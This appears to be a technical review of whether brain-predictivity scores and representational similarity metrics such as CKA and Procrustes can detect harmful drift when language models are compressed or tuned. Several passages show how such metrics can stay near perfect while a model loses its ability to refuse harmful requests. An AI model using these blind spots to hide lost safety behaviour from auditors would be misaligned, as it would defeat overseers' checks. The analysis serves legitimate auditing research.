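Suppose a model has 1,000 unrelated activations, each with a variance of 1, and only ten of them help to predict a voxel. Setting those ten to zero changes the activations by a total variance of 10 and destroys the prediction. Random errors with the same total variance, spread evenly over all 1,000 activations, would add an error variance of only 0.01 to each. The correlation with the voxel would be multiplied by √(1/1.01), a fall of about 0.5 percent. Only the first change would noticeably lower a brain score, although both are equally large. Real rounding errors are not so evenly spread,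 and heavy compression makes them much larger, which fits the sharp fall that Oota and colleagues found after removing half the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The contrast between the two studies may be partly due to the layers they measured. Merlin and Toneva measured brain predictivity at the last layer, where the brain head had been trained adversarially against the model. Oota and colleagues reported the best layer of each compressed model, which can hide damage in other layers.

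When compression lowers a model's brain score, lost ability is only one possible explanation, and how likely it is depends on how often scores fall in undamaged models. Suppose ten of 100 compressed models have lost some linguistic ability. If the score falls in eight of those ten and in 18 of the 90 undamaged models, only eight of the 26 falls, or 31 percent, occur in models that lost ability. Merlin and Toneva's experiment gives a reason to expect falls in damaged models, at least when the damage affects information that predicts brain activity, but it can't show how often harmless changes lower the score. Estimating that would take brain scores and behavioural tests on many compressed models, including repeated compressions of the same one.

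## Where does the comparison with the brain fail?

Someone checking a compressed or tuned model wants to know how much it differs from the original, but a brain score compares each version with brain recordings. A large change to the model can therefore leave the score the same, and a small change can shift it. Critics have also shown that features as simple as sentence length can produce a high score, and that very different models can get similar scores. Some of these problems matter less when researchers compare a model with its compressed copy, because they affect both scores in the same way.

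### Equal scores from different models

A score leaves part of each model's predictions unconstrained, which is why equally scored models can disagree so widely. Suppose two models' predictions each correlate at 0.4 with a voxel's recording. After scaling everything to a variance of 1, each set of predictions equals 0.4 times the recording plus a remainder. The remainder is unrelated to the recording and has a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If ρ is the correlation between the two remainders, the correlation between the two sets of predictions is

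0.4 × 0.4 + 0.84 × ρ = 0.16 + 0.84ρ

The scores don't limit ρ, which can be anything from −1 to 1, so the two sets of predictions can correlate at anything from −0.68 to 1. At −0.68, one model mostly predicts high activity where the other predicts low activity, even though their scores are equal. If both models scored 0.9, their predictions could still correlate as weakly as 0.62.

A compressed copy usually stays much closer to its original than this, but then the opposite problem arises. Suppose the copy's predictions correlate at 0.99 with the original's, and the original scores 0.4. The copy's score must lie within

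0.99 × 0.4 ± √((1 − 0.99²)(1 − 0.4²))

which is anywhere from 0.27 to 0.53. The result depends on whether the small difference between the versions happens to point towards the recording, away from it or in an unrelated direction. A change in the score therefore doesn't measure the size of the drift. The equal and opposite changes that AWQ and GPTQ caused in Qwen2.5-7B's score, for example, don't show which version had moved further.

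No brain score shows that a model is correct. A compressed copy is judged against the original model, which doesn't have the highest possible score, so a copy whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.42 has changed just as surely as one whose score falls to 0.38. For safety tuning, nobody knows whether learning to refuse should make a model's activations more or less like a brain's.

This problem remains when researchers compare a model with its modified copy, because each score is still measured against the brain recordings. They could reduce it by correlating the two versions' predictions, which needs no new data. That would measure drift only in the information that the regression uses. Comparing the activations directly would cover more information and wouldn't need brain recordings.

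### Shuffled test data

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined Schrimpf and colleagues' three datasets, focusing on two fMRI experiments in which people read passages of three or four sentences, with one recording per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues chose the test sentences at random (a shuffled split), so a test sentence could come from the same passage as several training sentences. Recordings made close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the training recordings contained information about the test recordings.

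To measure this leak, the researchers built a set of features that contained no language. Each sentence got its own column, with a 1 for that sentence and 0 for every other. A filter spread part of the 1 to neighbouring sentences in the same passage. If the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage evoked strong responses, a regression on these features would predict a strong response to the third. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the columns for the test passages contained only zeros during training, so the features predicted nothing.

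With shuffled splits, these time features predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL, the best model in the earlier study. They accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7 percent in the second. These shares come from fitting a regression with both sets of inputs. For example, if GPT2-XL alone explains 4 percent of the variance, the time features alone explain 5 percent, and both together explain 5.8 percent, then GPT2-XL adds 0.8 percentage points. That is 20 percent of what it explains alone, so the time features account for the other 80 percent.

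The split even changed which layers scored highest. In GPT2-XL, the early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers did best with whole passages held out. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

Comparing a model with its compressed or tuned copy only partly cancels this fault. The leak raises both versions' scores, but the size of the increase depends on how similar a model's activations are for neighbouring sentences, which compression or tuning can change. The leak may also cause a study that reports only the best layer to pick the wrong one.

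The problem affects some of the evidence on instruction tuning. Feghhi and colleagues report that Aw and colleagues used shuffled splits, and they re-examined two of the three datasets in that study. Aw and colleagues found their largest gain on recordings of people listening to stories, but GPT2-XL predicted those recordings no better than chance once whole stories were held out. Instruction tuning may still raise brain predictivity, but checking this requires repeating the analysis with whole passages and stories held out.

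Oota and colleagues' compression study avoids the leak because its test story was separate from the training stories. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) also holds out a whole Moth story. Oota and colleagues chose the ridge penalty using a random tenth of the training scans. This may have favoured too weak a penalty, but it could not leak information about the test story.

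### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Holding out whole passages removed the leak but left other simple explanations. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that untrained models, whose weights are random, predicted brain recordings surprisingly well, and suggested that the transformer architecture itself might make computations more brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found that the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98.4 percent of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment, and 100 percent in the second.

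A model's activations can reflect a sentence's length and its position in a passage without any training on language. One step in each layer turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average, so when the researchers summed the activations for all the words in a sentence, longer sentences had larger totals. GPT-2 models also add a different vector to the input at each position in the text, which gives sentences at the same place in different passages similar activations.

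For the trained model, the researchers added more complex features one step at a time. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the features accounted for at each step.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus separate lists for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
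| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Static word embeddings are fixed lists of numbers that stay the same whatever the surrounding words are. Most of what GPT2-XL explained in these recordings therefore required almost no use of context. The participants' brains may still have used context. Sentences at different positions in a passage may also differ in content, and a regression can't show which of two overlapping features the brain responds to.

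These confounds largely cancel between a model and its copy, because both receive sentences of the same length in the same positions. But they also dilute any real difference. Suppose the original model explains 4 percent of a voxel's variance, with 3.2 points coming from simple features and 0.8 from the use of context. If compression destroys half of the contextual part, the explained variance falls to 3.6 percent and the correlation drops from 0.20 to 0.19. If compression destroys all of it, the correlation drops to 0.18, which is still 89 percent of the original score.

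Compression could also change how strongly a model encodes length or position, which would change the score without affecting how well the model processes language. Researchers can handle both problems by including the simple features in each regression and comparing only how much each version of the model improves the prediction beyond those features.

### How far the criticism extends

In a larger analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), the same team, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, tested 45 models on the same three datasets. With proper splits, GPT-style models no longer had a consistent advantage. Among models that use context, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with a higher brain score. On the passages, adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved prediction in only about 3.4 percent of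 voxels.

Hadidi and colleagues limit these conclusions to the three datasets. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffled splits in only one. The leak itself is more general, since *LITcoder* found that shuffled splits inflated scores on two other datasets of people listening to stories.

Samuel Nastase urged this kind of restraint when reviewing an earlier draft in *Open reviews* (2025). Nastase agreed that the shuffled splits were a mistake but feared that readers would dismiss the whole field. The three datasets had only ten, five and five participants, and most of the texts were short and artificial. An fMRI study of 100 people had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores that was absent here.

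Nastase also questioned using only voxels that respond more to sentences than to nonwords. These voxels may be highly active during every sentence, but an encoding model can only predict activity that varies between sentences. Hadidi and colleagues list this as a limitation and accept that it may have favoured the simple features.

Language models seem to have more of an advantage on longer stories. *LITcoder* compared them with word rate (the number of words per scan) and static word embeddings on three story datasets, including Moth recordings, and the language models predicted brain activity best on all three. It did not measure how much of their score the simple features could account for. Antonello and colleagues found a positional signal in stories too, in the first 100 seconds, and excluded that part from testing. That would be about a sixth of a ten-minute test story like the one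 in the compression study.

### Two replies from new experiments

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether any similar network would predict brain recordings, whatever its training data. Three models trained on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less on recordings of people reading 243 sentences, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23. Training on language therefore matters, but static word embeddings are also trained on text, so this result is compatible with the finding that such embeddings explain much of the score.

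The recordings came from the second of the two passage experiments, but Parra did not test sentence length, position or static embeddings as rival explanations. Parra also doesn't say whether sentences from the same passage stayed together in the five splits. Removing the models' information about word positions lowered scores by up to 0.4. Parra attributes the drop to lost sentence structure, but it could partly reflect the positional signal that Feghhi and colleagues describe.

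*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli et al., 2025) offers evidence that is harder to explain by simple features. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. For nine layers of each language model, the researchers found the moment around each word at which brain activity best predicted the layer's activations. A normal encoding model does the reverse, predicting brain activity from the activations.

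Deeper layers of the language models matched later brain activity. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99, and untrained models did not show the pattern. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. Sentence length and position alone would not obviously explain why deeper layers match later activity.

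This timing measure would still be a poor detector of damage. Raugel and colleagues divide each layer's curve by its own maximum before they locate the peak. If compression halved the match at every moment, the rescaled curve would be identical, so the timing score would not change.

### Stricter controls on other recordings

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) tested eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on one MEG dataset and two sets of recordings from electrodes in the brain. Each score had to beat the strongest of several controls, such as random features that changed as slowly as the real ones. Only 67 of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic measure passed. Of these, 38 came from people watching films, 29 from people listening to a podcast and none from the MEG data.

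Jia concludes that language models can help predict brain activity, but that this alone does not show that they process language as the brain does. The distinction is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much the models contribute. Before any comparison with the controls, 5,541 of 11,232 scores (49 percent) were positive, about what chance would produce. The average correlations per participant were 0.006, 0.003 and −0.0001. The method may have detected too little signal, although it did recover a strong artificial one. Using the strongest of several noisy controls for comparison also makes it harder to show that the models contribute anything.

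Controls of this kind cancel out when a model is compared with its copy only if researchers use the same controls for both. Some of Jia's controls are shifted or reordered versions of the model's own activations, so they would change with the model. The results also give little reason to expect such a test to distinguish similar models, since DistilGPT-2, the distilled version of GPT-2, passed in nine combinations, as many as GPT-2.

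### Can a brain score identify the right model?

With a real brain, nobody knows which model is right, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with an artificial image-recognition network. They tried to predict its activations from six candidate models, using the same kind of regression as brain studies. One candidate had the same architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections) as the target, usually with different random starting weights. The activations contained no measurement noise, so the test was far easier than one with brain recordings.

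The right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers in three of the targets. For example, a network with feedback connections was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, which has none. CKA, which compares the arrangement of images instead of fitting a regression, always ranked the right architecture first, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

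Han and colleagues then removed the target's own architecture from the candidates and compared two broad families, convolutional networks and transformers. The two families' scores did not differ significantly for 10 target layers with regression and for 15 with CKA. A high score is also hard to interpret because AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet.

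Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used each model to simulate answers that varied as much as people's do, and fitted all 20 models to the simulated answers. The model that had produced the answers should have predicted them best, but it did so less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of simulated judgments. Picking a model at random would be right 5 percent of the time.

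Avitan and Golan trace the errors mainly to the fitting step, which reshapes each model's activations to match the data and so removes some of the differences between models. More flexible fitting improved the predictions but made the models harder to tell apart. The study used judgments rather than brain recordings, so its error rate may not apply to brain scores.

Part of this problem goes away when engineers compare a compressed model with its original, because they know which version is the original and any bias towards a particular architecture affects both. The flexibility of the regression remains a problem, because a newly fitted regression can compensate for drift in the compressed model's activations. Researchers could instead fit the regression on the original model and apply the same regression weights to the compressed model's activations. Quantization and pruning keep each activation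 in the same position, so those weights would still apply, and drift in the information they use would change the predictions.

A pattern of scores may also distinguish models better than a single score does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* examined vision models that seemed equivalent when matched with one brain region at a time. It then tested whether a model matched to one region also had that region's pattern of similarity to the others. These patterns were very stable across people, but the seemingly equivalent models differed sharply. Applying the test to a language model and its compressed copy could reveal changes that an average over voxels hides, but the two versions would probably differ much less than the vision models did.

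## How are two versions of a model compared directly?

An auditor with both the original and the changed model can compare them without brain recordings. The auditor runs the same texts through both models and saves the activations at each layer. This produces two tables per layer, X for the original model and Y for the changed one, with one row per input and one column per activation. An input can be a single token or a whole text. For a whole text, the auditor averages its tokens' activations into one row.

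Compression and tuning normally keep each activation in the same column, so the simplest comparison is to subtract one version's table from the other's or to take the cosine between matching rows. Most studies instead use a score such as CKA, which measures how similarly the two versions arrange the inputs relative to one another.

### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) and used it to compare networks trained from different random starting weights. Such networks can hold the same information in different columns, so subtracting their tables would be meaningless. The usual version, linear CKA, is

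CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The auditor first subtracts each column's average. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

CKA can also be calculated by comparing inputs in pairs. Multiplying the activations of two inputs and adding up the products gives a number that is positive if the inputs lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. Each model has a table of these numbers for all pairs of inputs, XXᵀ for one and YYᵀ for the other. CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is written out as one long list. It is 1 if the tables match apart from an overall scale.

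In the original model, the four sentences from the explanation of RSA had activations of (1, 1), (1, 2), (5, 1) and (5, 4). In the changed model, the first activation was a fifth as large.

1. The column averages in the original are 3 and 2. Subtracting them leaves (−2, −1), (−2, 0), (2, −1) and (2, 2).
2. For sentences C and D, the original gives 2 × 2 + (−1) × 2 = 2. The changed model gives 0.4 × 0.4 + (−1) × 2 = −1.84, so the two sentences now lie on opposite sides of the average.
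3. Multiplying every entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and adding up the results gives 62.88.
4. The norms of the two tables are 18 and 6.14, so CKA is 62.88 / (18 × 6.14) = 0.57.

### Procrustes distance and nearest neighbours

Procrustes distance measures what remains after rotating one table to fit the other as closely as possible. Once the auditor has centred both tables and scaled each to a norm of 1, its square is

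d² = min ‖XR − Y‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖⁎

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections R. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along its main directions. The squared distance runs from 0 to 2. Some studies report the nuclear norm as a similarity between 0 and 1. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) also converts that similarity into an angle.

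For the four sentences, the same change gives a Procrustes similarity of 0.81 and a CKA of 0.57, so a value from one metric can't be judged by the standards of another. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), CKA's values also have no intuitive meaning. For example, a CKA of 0.57 does not mean that 57 percent of anything was preserved.

CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment) restricts CKA's comparison to inputs that are close together. For each input, it finds the k others with the most similar activations in each model. It then adds up the products as CKA does, but only for pairs that are neighbours in both models. Finally, it divides the result by the corresponding sums for each model compared with itself. Rearranging inputs that are far apart in both models barely affects the score.

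Jaccard similarity is a simpler, related measure. For each input, it divides the number of neighbours that appear in both models by the number that appear in either, then averages the results over all inputs. For the four sentences, we can count just the nearest neighbour of each. In the original model, A and B are nearest to each other, and so are C and D. In the changed model, A's nearest neighbour is C, C's is A and D's is B. Only B keeps its neighbour, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.25.

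### Changes that leave the scores the same

The table shows how five kinds of change affect the three types of score when Procrustes uses scaled tables and the neighbour scores use ordinary distances.

| Change to the activations | CKA | Procrustes | Neighbour scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input shifts by the same amount | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| One number multiplies all activations | No effect | No effect | No effect |
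| All inputs rotate together | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| One direction shrinks | Small effect if its variance was low | Larger effect | Depends on whether neighbours change |
| One input moves very far away | Can fall almost to 0 | Can fall almost to 0 | Little effect |

Ignoring rotations makes sense when comparing networks trained separately, but a rotation inside one model can seriously damage its behavior. The toy model from the first section refuses when its activation b is above 1. Suppose a change swaps a and b without adjusting the later layers. A harmless exam question that used to give (3, 0.5) now gives (0.5, 3), so the model refuses it. A swap is a reflection, so CKA is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

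Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, gives a numerical example. Rotating a set of activations so that each column held one principal component left CKA at 1.000. A different measure, which checks whether random halves of the columns arrange the inputs alike, fell from 0.903 to nearly zero. (Principal components are independent directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them.)

Comparing the two models' activations for each input detects a rotation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore reports both CKA and the cosine similarity for each input when it compares language models fine-tuned on clean and corrupted data. If the cosine similarity falls while CKA stays near 1, the activations have mostly rotated. Whether the rotation does any harm depends on whether the later layers changed to match it.

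### Losing a direction with little variance

CKA can also stay close to 1 when a model loses information altogether. Suppose a layer's activations vary along two independent directions with variances of 10 and 1, and compression deletes the second. The original's XᵀX is then proportional to a table with 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and the compressed model's YᵀY to one with 10 and 0. This gives

CKA = 10² / (√(10² + 1²) × 10) = √(100/101) ≈ 0.995

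If the deleted direction carried refusal, the model could stop refusing harmful requests entirely and still have a CKA of 0.995. Procrustes similarity would fall further, to √(10/11), or 0.953, because it depends on the two directions' variances, which have a ratio of 10 to 1. CKA depends on the squared variances, which have a ratio of 100 to 1. Deleting the first, higher-variance direction instead would lower CKA to 0.10. Raju found a similar effect in real activations, where removing only the largest principal component reduced CKA to 0.27.

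Adding harmful requests to the inputs would raise the variance along the refusal direction, as it would in brain recordings. If harmful requests make up half of the toy model's inputs, b has a variance of about 3.1. If the other direction's variance stays at 10, deleting b gives a CKA of 0.956. But an auditor who includes harmful requests already suspects a problem with refusals, and could count the refusals instead.

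Neighbour scores may do better here. When many inputs lie close together along the first direction, small differences along the second decide which is nearest, so deleting the second direction would change many neighbours. But small rounding errors that don't harm the model could also change many neighbours.

### Too few inputs

CKA is too high when there are few inputs and many activations per input. Two unrelated sets of activations should score 0, but their expected score is roughly d / (n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the effective number of directions along which the activations vary. With 50 inputs and 4,096 equally important directions, unrelated activations would score about 0.99. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, but even with d = 100 the score would be about 0.67. With the same d and 10,000 inputs, it would be about 0.01.

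Most of the excess comes from comparing each input with itself. Those entries are never negative in either table, so they always add to the agreement. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* gives a correction that replaces the numerator ‖XᵀY‖² with

H = ‖XᵀY‖² − n/(n − 2) × R + T / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

R is the sum, over all inputs, of the squared length of the input's row in X times the squared length of its row in Y. T is the sum of all squared entries in X times the sum of all squared entries in Y. The auditor calculates H for X with Y, for X with itself and for Y with itself, then divides the first value by the square root of the product of the other two.

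For the four sentences, the correction lowers the score from 0.57 to −0.14. Four inputs are too few to show that the two models arrange sentences alike, even though one is a simple modification of the other. Uncorrected scores are especially risky in an audit because the bias raises them, which makes drift look smaller than it is.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that, for image models, linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 images, and a variant that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000. Comparing language models may require more tokens than that, because tokens from the same document are not independent samples.

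### Early tests of the metrics

A good metric should respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured both, mostly on BERT. In one test they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted the loss as detectable once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

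CKA distance did not reach the baseline, the distance between models trained from different seeds, until 97 percent of the components had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing gives 50. Procrustes distance reached the baseline at about 85 percent deletion, when the probe's accuracy was 70 percent. The baseline was high for this purpose, because a compressed copy starts much closer to its original than a model trained from another seed does. A lower baseline would have revealed the deletion sooner.

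In another test, closer to an auditor's problem, Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task with different seeds. The copies performed alike on ordinary sentences but scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 60 percent on trick questions, in which two sentences share words but one does not follow from the other. The researchers measured the distance between each copy's activations on ordinary sentences and those of the copy that did best on the trick questions. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in trick-question accuracy was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Activations on ordinary text can therefore contain some evidence of behaviour on unusual text. But the result did not carry over to a second set of models, where the correlations were about 0.23 for questions involving antonyms and about 0.1 for questions involving numbers.

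*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity metrics on six tests. Two tests measured whether a metric tracks differences in models' predictions. The other four measured whether it detects differences built into the experiment, such as training some models on random labels. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for models that process graphs.

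CKA came first but was not always accurate. For BERT on film reviews, its correlation was 0.48 with differences in output probabilities and −0.06 with differences in accuracy. The correlations for Jaccard similarity were 0.54 and 0.17. Differences in accuracy may be harder to predict because gains and losses in correct answers cancel out. Jaccard similarity was also better at separating BERT models that had learned to rely on a planted shortcut from those that had not, scoring 0.64 against CKA's 0.38, where 1 is perfect. ReSi does not include CKNNA, so the Jaccard results are only indirect evidence about CKNNA.

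CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) derived a formula for CKA when the activations for some inputs move very far from the rest. If the activations for one of 10,000 inputs move this way, and the activations vary along about 100 effective directions, the formula gives a CKA of about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 have not moved. In an image-recognition network, moving the activations for a whole class of images further from the others drove CKA towards 0, yet one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved activations with over 90 percent accuracy.

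Davari and colleagues then retrained the network so that the CKA scores between its layers were high everywhere, low everywhere or arranged in the shape of a Christmas tree. Accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original 85.9 percent. They engineered these changes and acknowledge that many applications will not encounter them. Still, language models produce a few very large activations, so an auditor should recalculate the score without the one or two inputs that might dominate it and see whether it changes much.

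### A warning from emotion representations

Recent work on language models shows how much a similarity score can depend on the procedure. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used RSA on all 210 pairs of 21 emotions to compare how 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters represent them. Jeong gave each model short passages describing people who felt an emotion and averaged the activations at the last token of each passage.

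A second procedure, which Jeong used to study quantization, had the models write stories instead of reading them. The table combines results from both.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, reading | 0.81 |
| Base and instruction-tuned versions in five model families, reading | 0.92 to 0.985 |
| 16-bit and 8-bit Mistral 7B, writing | 0.215 |
| 16-bit and 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B, writing | 0.527 |
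| 16-bit Mistral 7B, reading and writing | 0.091 |
| 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B, reading and writing | 0.355 |
| Mistral 7B, writing, with different analysis settings | 0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, writing, with different analysis settings | 0.033 |

The models in the first row behave very differently. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct one in 80 percent of cases and Llama in 20 percent. Llama was also better at following format instructions, such as answering in exactly three sentences. Jeong calls these traits "compliance", but neither involves refusing harmful requests. Models with similar arrangements of emotions therefore do not necessarily behave similarly, although this is only one pair and there was little reason to expect emotions to govern these traits.

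The two results in the table come from different procedures, so the much larger apparent change in Mistral doesn't establish that rounding it to 8 bits altered it more than replacing one company's model with another's. In the quantization test, each version wrote its own stories, and Jeong took the activations from halfway through them. Once the two versions choose a different word, their stories can diverge, so the comparison mixes differences in the text with differences in how the models process it. A direct comparison should give both versions identical text.

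The last four rows show how large such effects can be. Mistral's correlation with itself was 0.091 when it read passages in one test and wrote stories in the other. Changing eight settings of the writing procedure together, including the prompts, the layer and the token position, lowered the correlation to about 0.02 or 0.03. All of these values are smaller than those for quantization. Jeong does not report repeating the 16-bit writing test with new stories, so how much of the drop to 0.215 came from rounding is unknown.

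The main text and a figure caption also disagree about the settings test. The main text says the version with different settings ran at 8 bits, while the caption says 16. The caption is probably correct, because at 8 bits the settings test and the quantization test would be the same comparison and could not give both 0.019 and 0.215.

Gemma-3-1B's base and instruction-tuned versions correlated at just 0.19. In the base version, activations for unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so they all pointed in nearly the same direction. The small remaining differences may be mostly noise, and Jeong advises treating scores from such models as unreliable.

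### Baselines, thresholds and error rates

An auditor can use a drift score to flag harmful changes only after learning what scores harmless changes produce. Running the original model repeatedly, as Blagojevich and Sunderland did when counting flips, gives the smallest baseline. Quantizing the model several times with different calibration texts gives a more realistic baseline, provided the copies show no damage on behavioural tests, including tests of refusals.

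Other baselines measure different things. Ding and colleagues compare models trained from different random seeds, which measures how much two separately trained models differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite data, randomly splits the activations on clean inputs in half and compares the halves. If each row in one half is then paired with a row from a different input, the result is the CKA score for unrelated inputs, not the variation in CKA between repeat runs.

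The auditor then sets a threshold and measures two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless copies that exceed the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of damaged copies that don't. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms.

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) reports both kinds of error for language models. Raju made small low-rank changes to the models' weights and counted a change as harmless if accuracy at classifying film-review sentiment fell by less than 1 percent. A drift score above 5 percent counted as an alarm. The last column of the table gives the probability that a damaged copy has a higher drift score than a harmless one.

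| Metric | False-alarm rate | Damaged copy scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 7.3% | 0.990 |
| CKA | 7.3% | 0.987 |
| Procrustes | 44% | 0.988 |

The false-alarm rates in a figure caption are slightly lower, at 6.5 percent for RSA and 38.7 percent for Procrustes. Raju calls the first metric Shesha, but it is the same as RSA when used to measure drift.

Raju concludes that Procrustes is too sensitive for routine monitoring. But the main problem seems to have been the shared threshold, since all three metrics separate damaged from harmless copies almost equally well (last column). In a related test on sentence-embedding models, Raju added increasing amounts of noise to the activations. Procrustes drift passed 5 percent before accuracy fell, and had reached 15 percent when RSA drift reached 5 percent. A 15 percent threshold for Procrustes would therefore have raised the alarm at about the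 same point as a 5 percent threshold for RSA. When Raju set each metric's threshold to give 5 percent false alarms, RSA caught 90.2 percent of damaged copies and Procrustes 85.4 percent, a much smaller gap than with the shared threshold.

These error rates apply only to the kind of damage that Raju measured, using accuracy from a linear probe, not from the model's answers. If a probe could still separate good reviews from bad ones, a copy that no longer refused any request would count as undamaged, and flagging it would count as a false alarm.

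Checking more layers raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 32 layers has its own threshold with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and the layers vary independently, a harmless copy has an 81 percent chance of exceeding at least one threshold. Neighbouring layers tend to change together, so the real figure would be lower, but the auditor should still measure the false-alarm rate for the whole procedure rather than for one layer.

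Measuring low error rates also takes many model versions. Kadadekar's 45 quantized versions would be a natural test set, because nine lost refusals while their text quality held up. Even if a metric flagged all nine and none of the other 36, its true miss rate could be as high as 28 percent and its false-alarm rate as high as 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

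## Do direct comparisons reveal damage from compression?

Direct comparisons reveal severe damage from compression but are unreliable for detecting the milder damage that benchmarks might miss. In several studies, CKA stayed high while a model lost accuracy, and in one it fell sharply while accuracy recovered.

### More drift, better scores

The clearest disagreement between CKA and benchmarks is in *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), where Tu, Zhao and colleagues compressed two reasoning models to NVFP4. This is a 4-bit format from Nvidia in which every 16 numbers share a scale. Plain rounding lowered both models' scores. Distillation can recover some of this loss by training the 4-bit copy to minimise the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the original's. This training doesn't directly constrain the activations, so they can change in any way that still produces the right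 outputs.

Tu and colleagues also tried adding a second loss term that penalises low CKA between the copy and the original at every layer. The table gives each version's percentage scores on competition mathematics (AIME25), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Version | AIME25 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average CKA | Last-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, original | 89.1 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 1 | 1 |
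| Rounded | 85.0 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| Distilled on outputs | 87.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| Distilled on outputs and CKA | 88.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounded | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Distilled on outputs | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Distilled on outputs and CKA | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

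In Nemotron, distillation on outputs recovered 2.9 of the 4.1 AIME25 points lost to rounding, while last-layer CKA fell from 0.983 to 0.740. CKA therefore detected a large internal change that the benchmark scores did not show.

But an auditor who used CKA to choose between the rounded and the distilled version would have picked the worse one. More strikingly, rounding lowered Qwen3-4B's AIME25 score by 16.7 points, yet its average CKA was 1.00 to two decimal places. Of the model's three 4-bit versions, the one with the highest CKA scored lowest on all three benchmarks. An alarm set at a 5 percent drop in last-layer CKA would have flagged the version distilled on outputs but not the rounded version, which performed worse.

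### Was the hidden drift harmful?

Tu and colleagues think direct comparisons can reveal damage from compression. They argue that training the copy on the original's outputs lets it learn shortcuts that reproduce the original's probabilities but disrupt the internal structure needed for long reasoning. Their main evidence is that adding the CKA term raised the scores.

The gains in Nemotron are small. AIME25 has 30 problems, and each version tried every problem 16 times, so the rise from 87.9 to 88.3 percent is two more correct attempts out of 480. GPQA did not change, and LiveCodeBench rose by 1.4 points. Qwen3-4B gained more, rising 3.8 points on AIME25, 1.6 on GPQA and 1.9 on LiveCodeBench.

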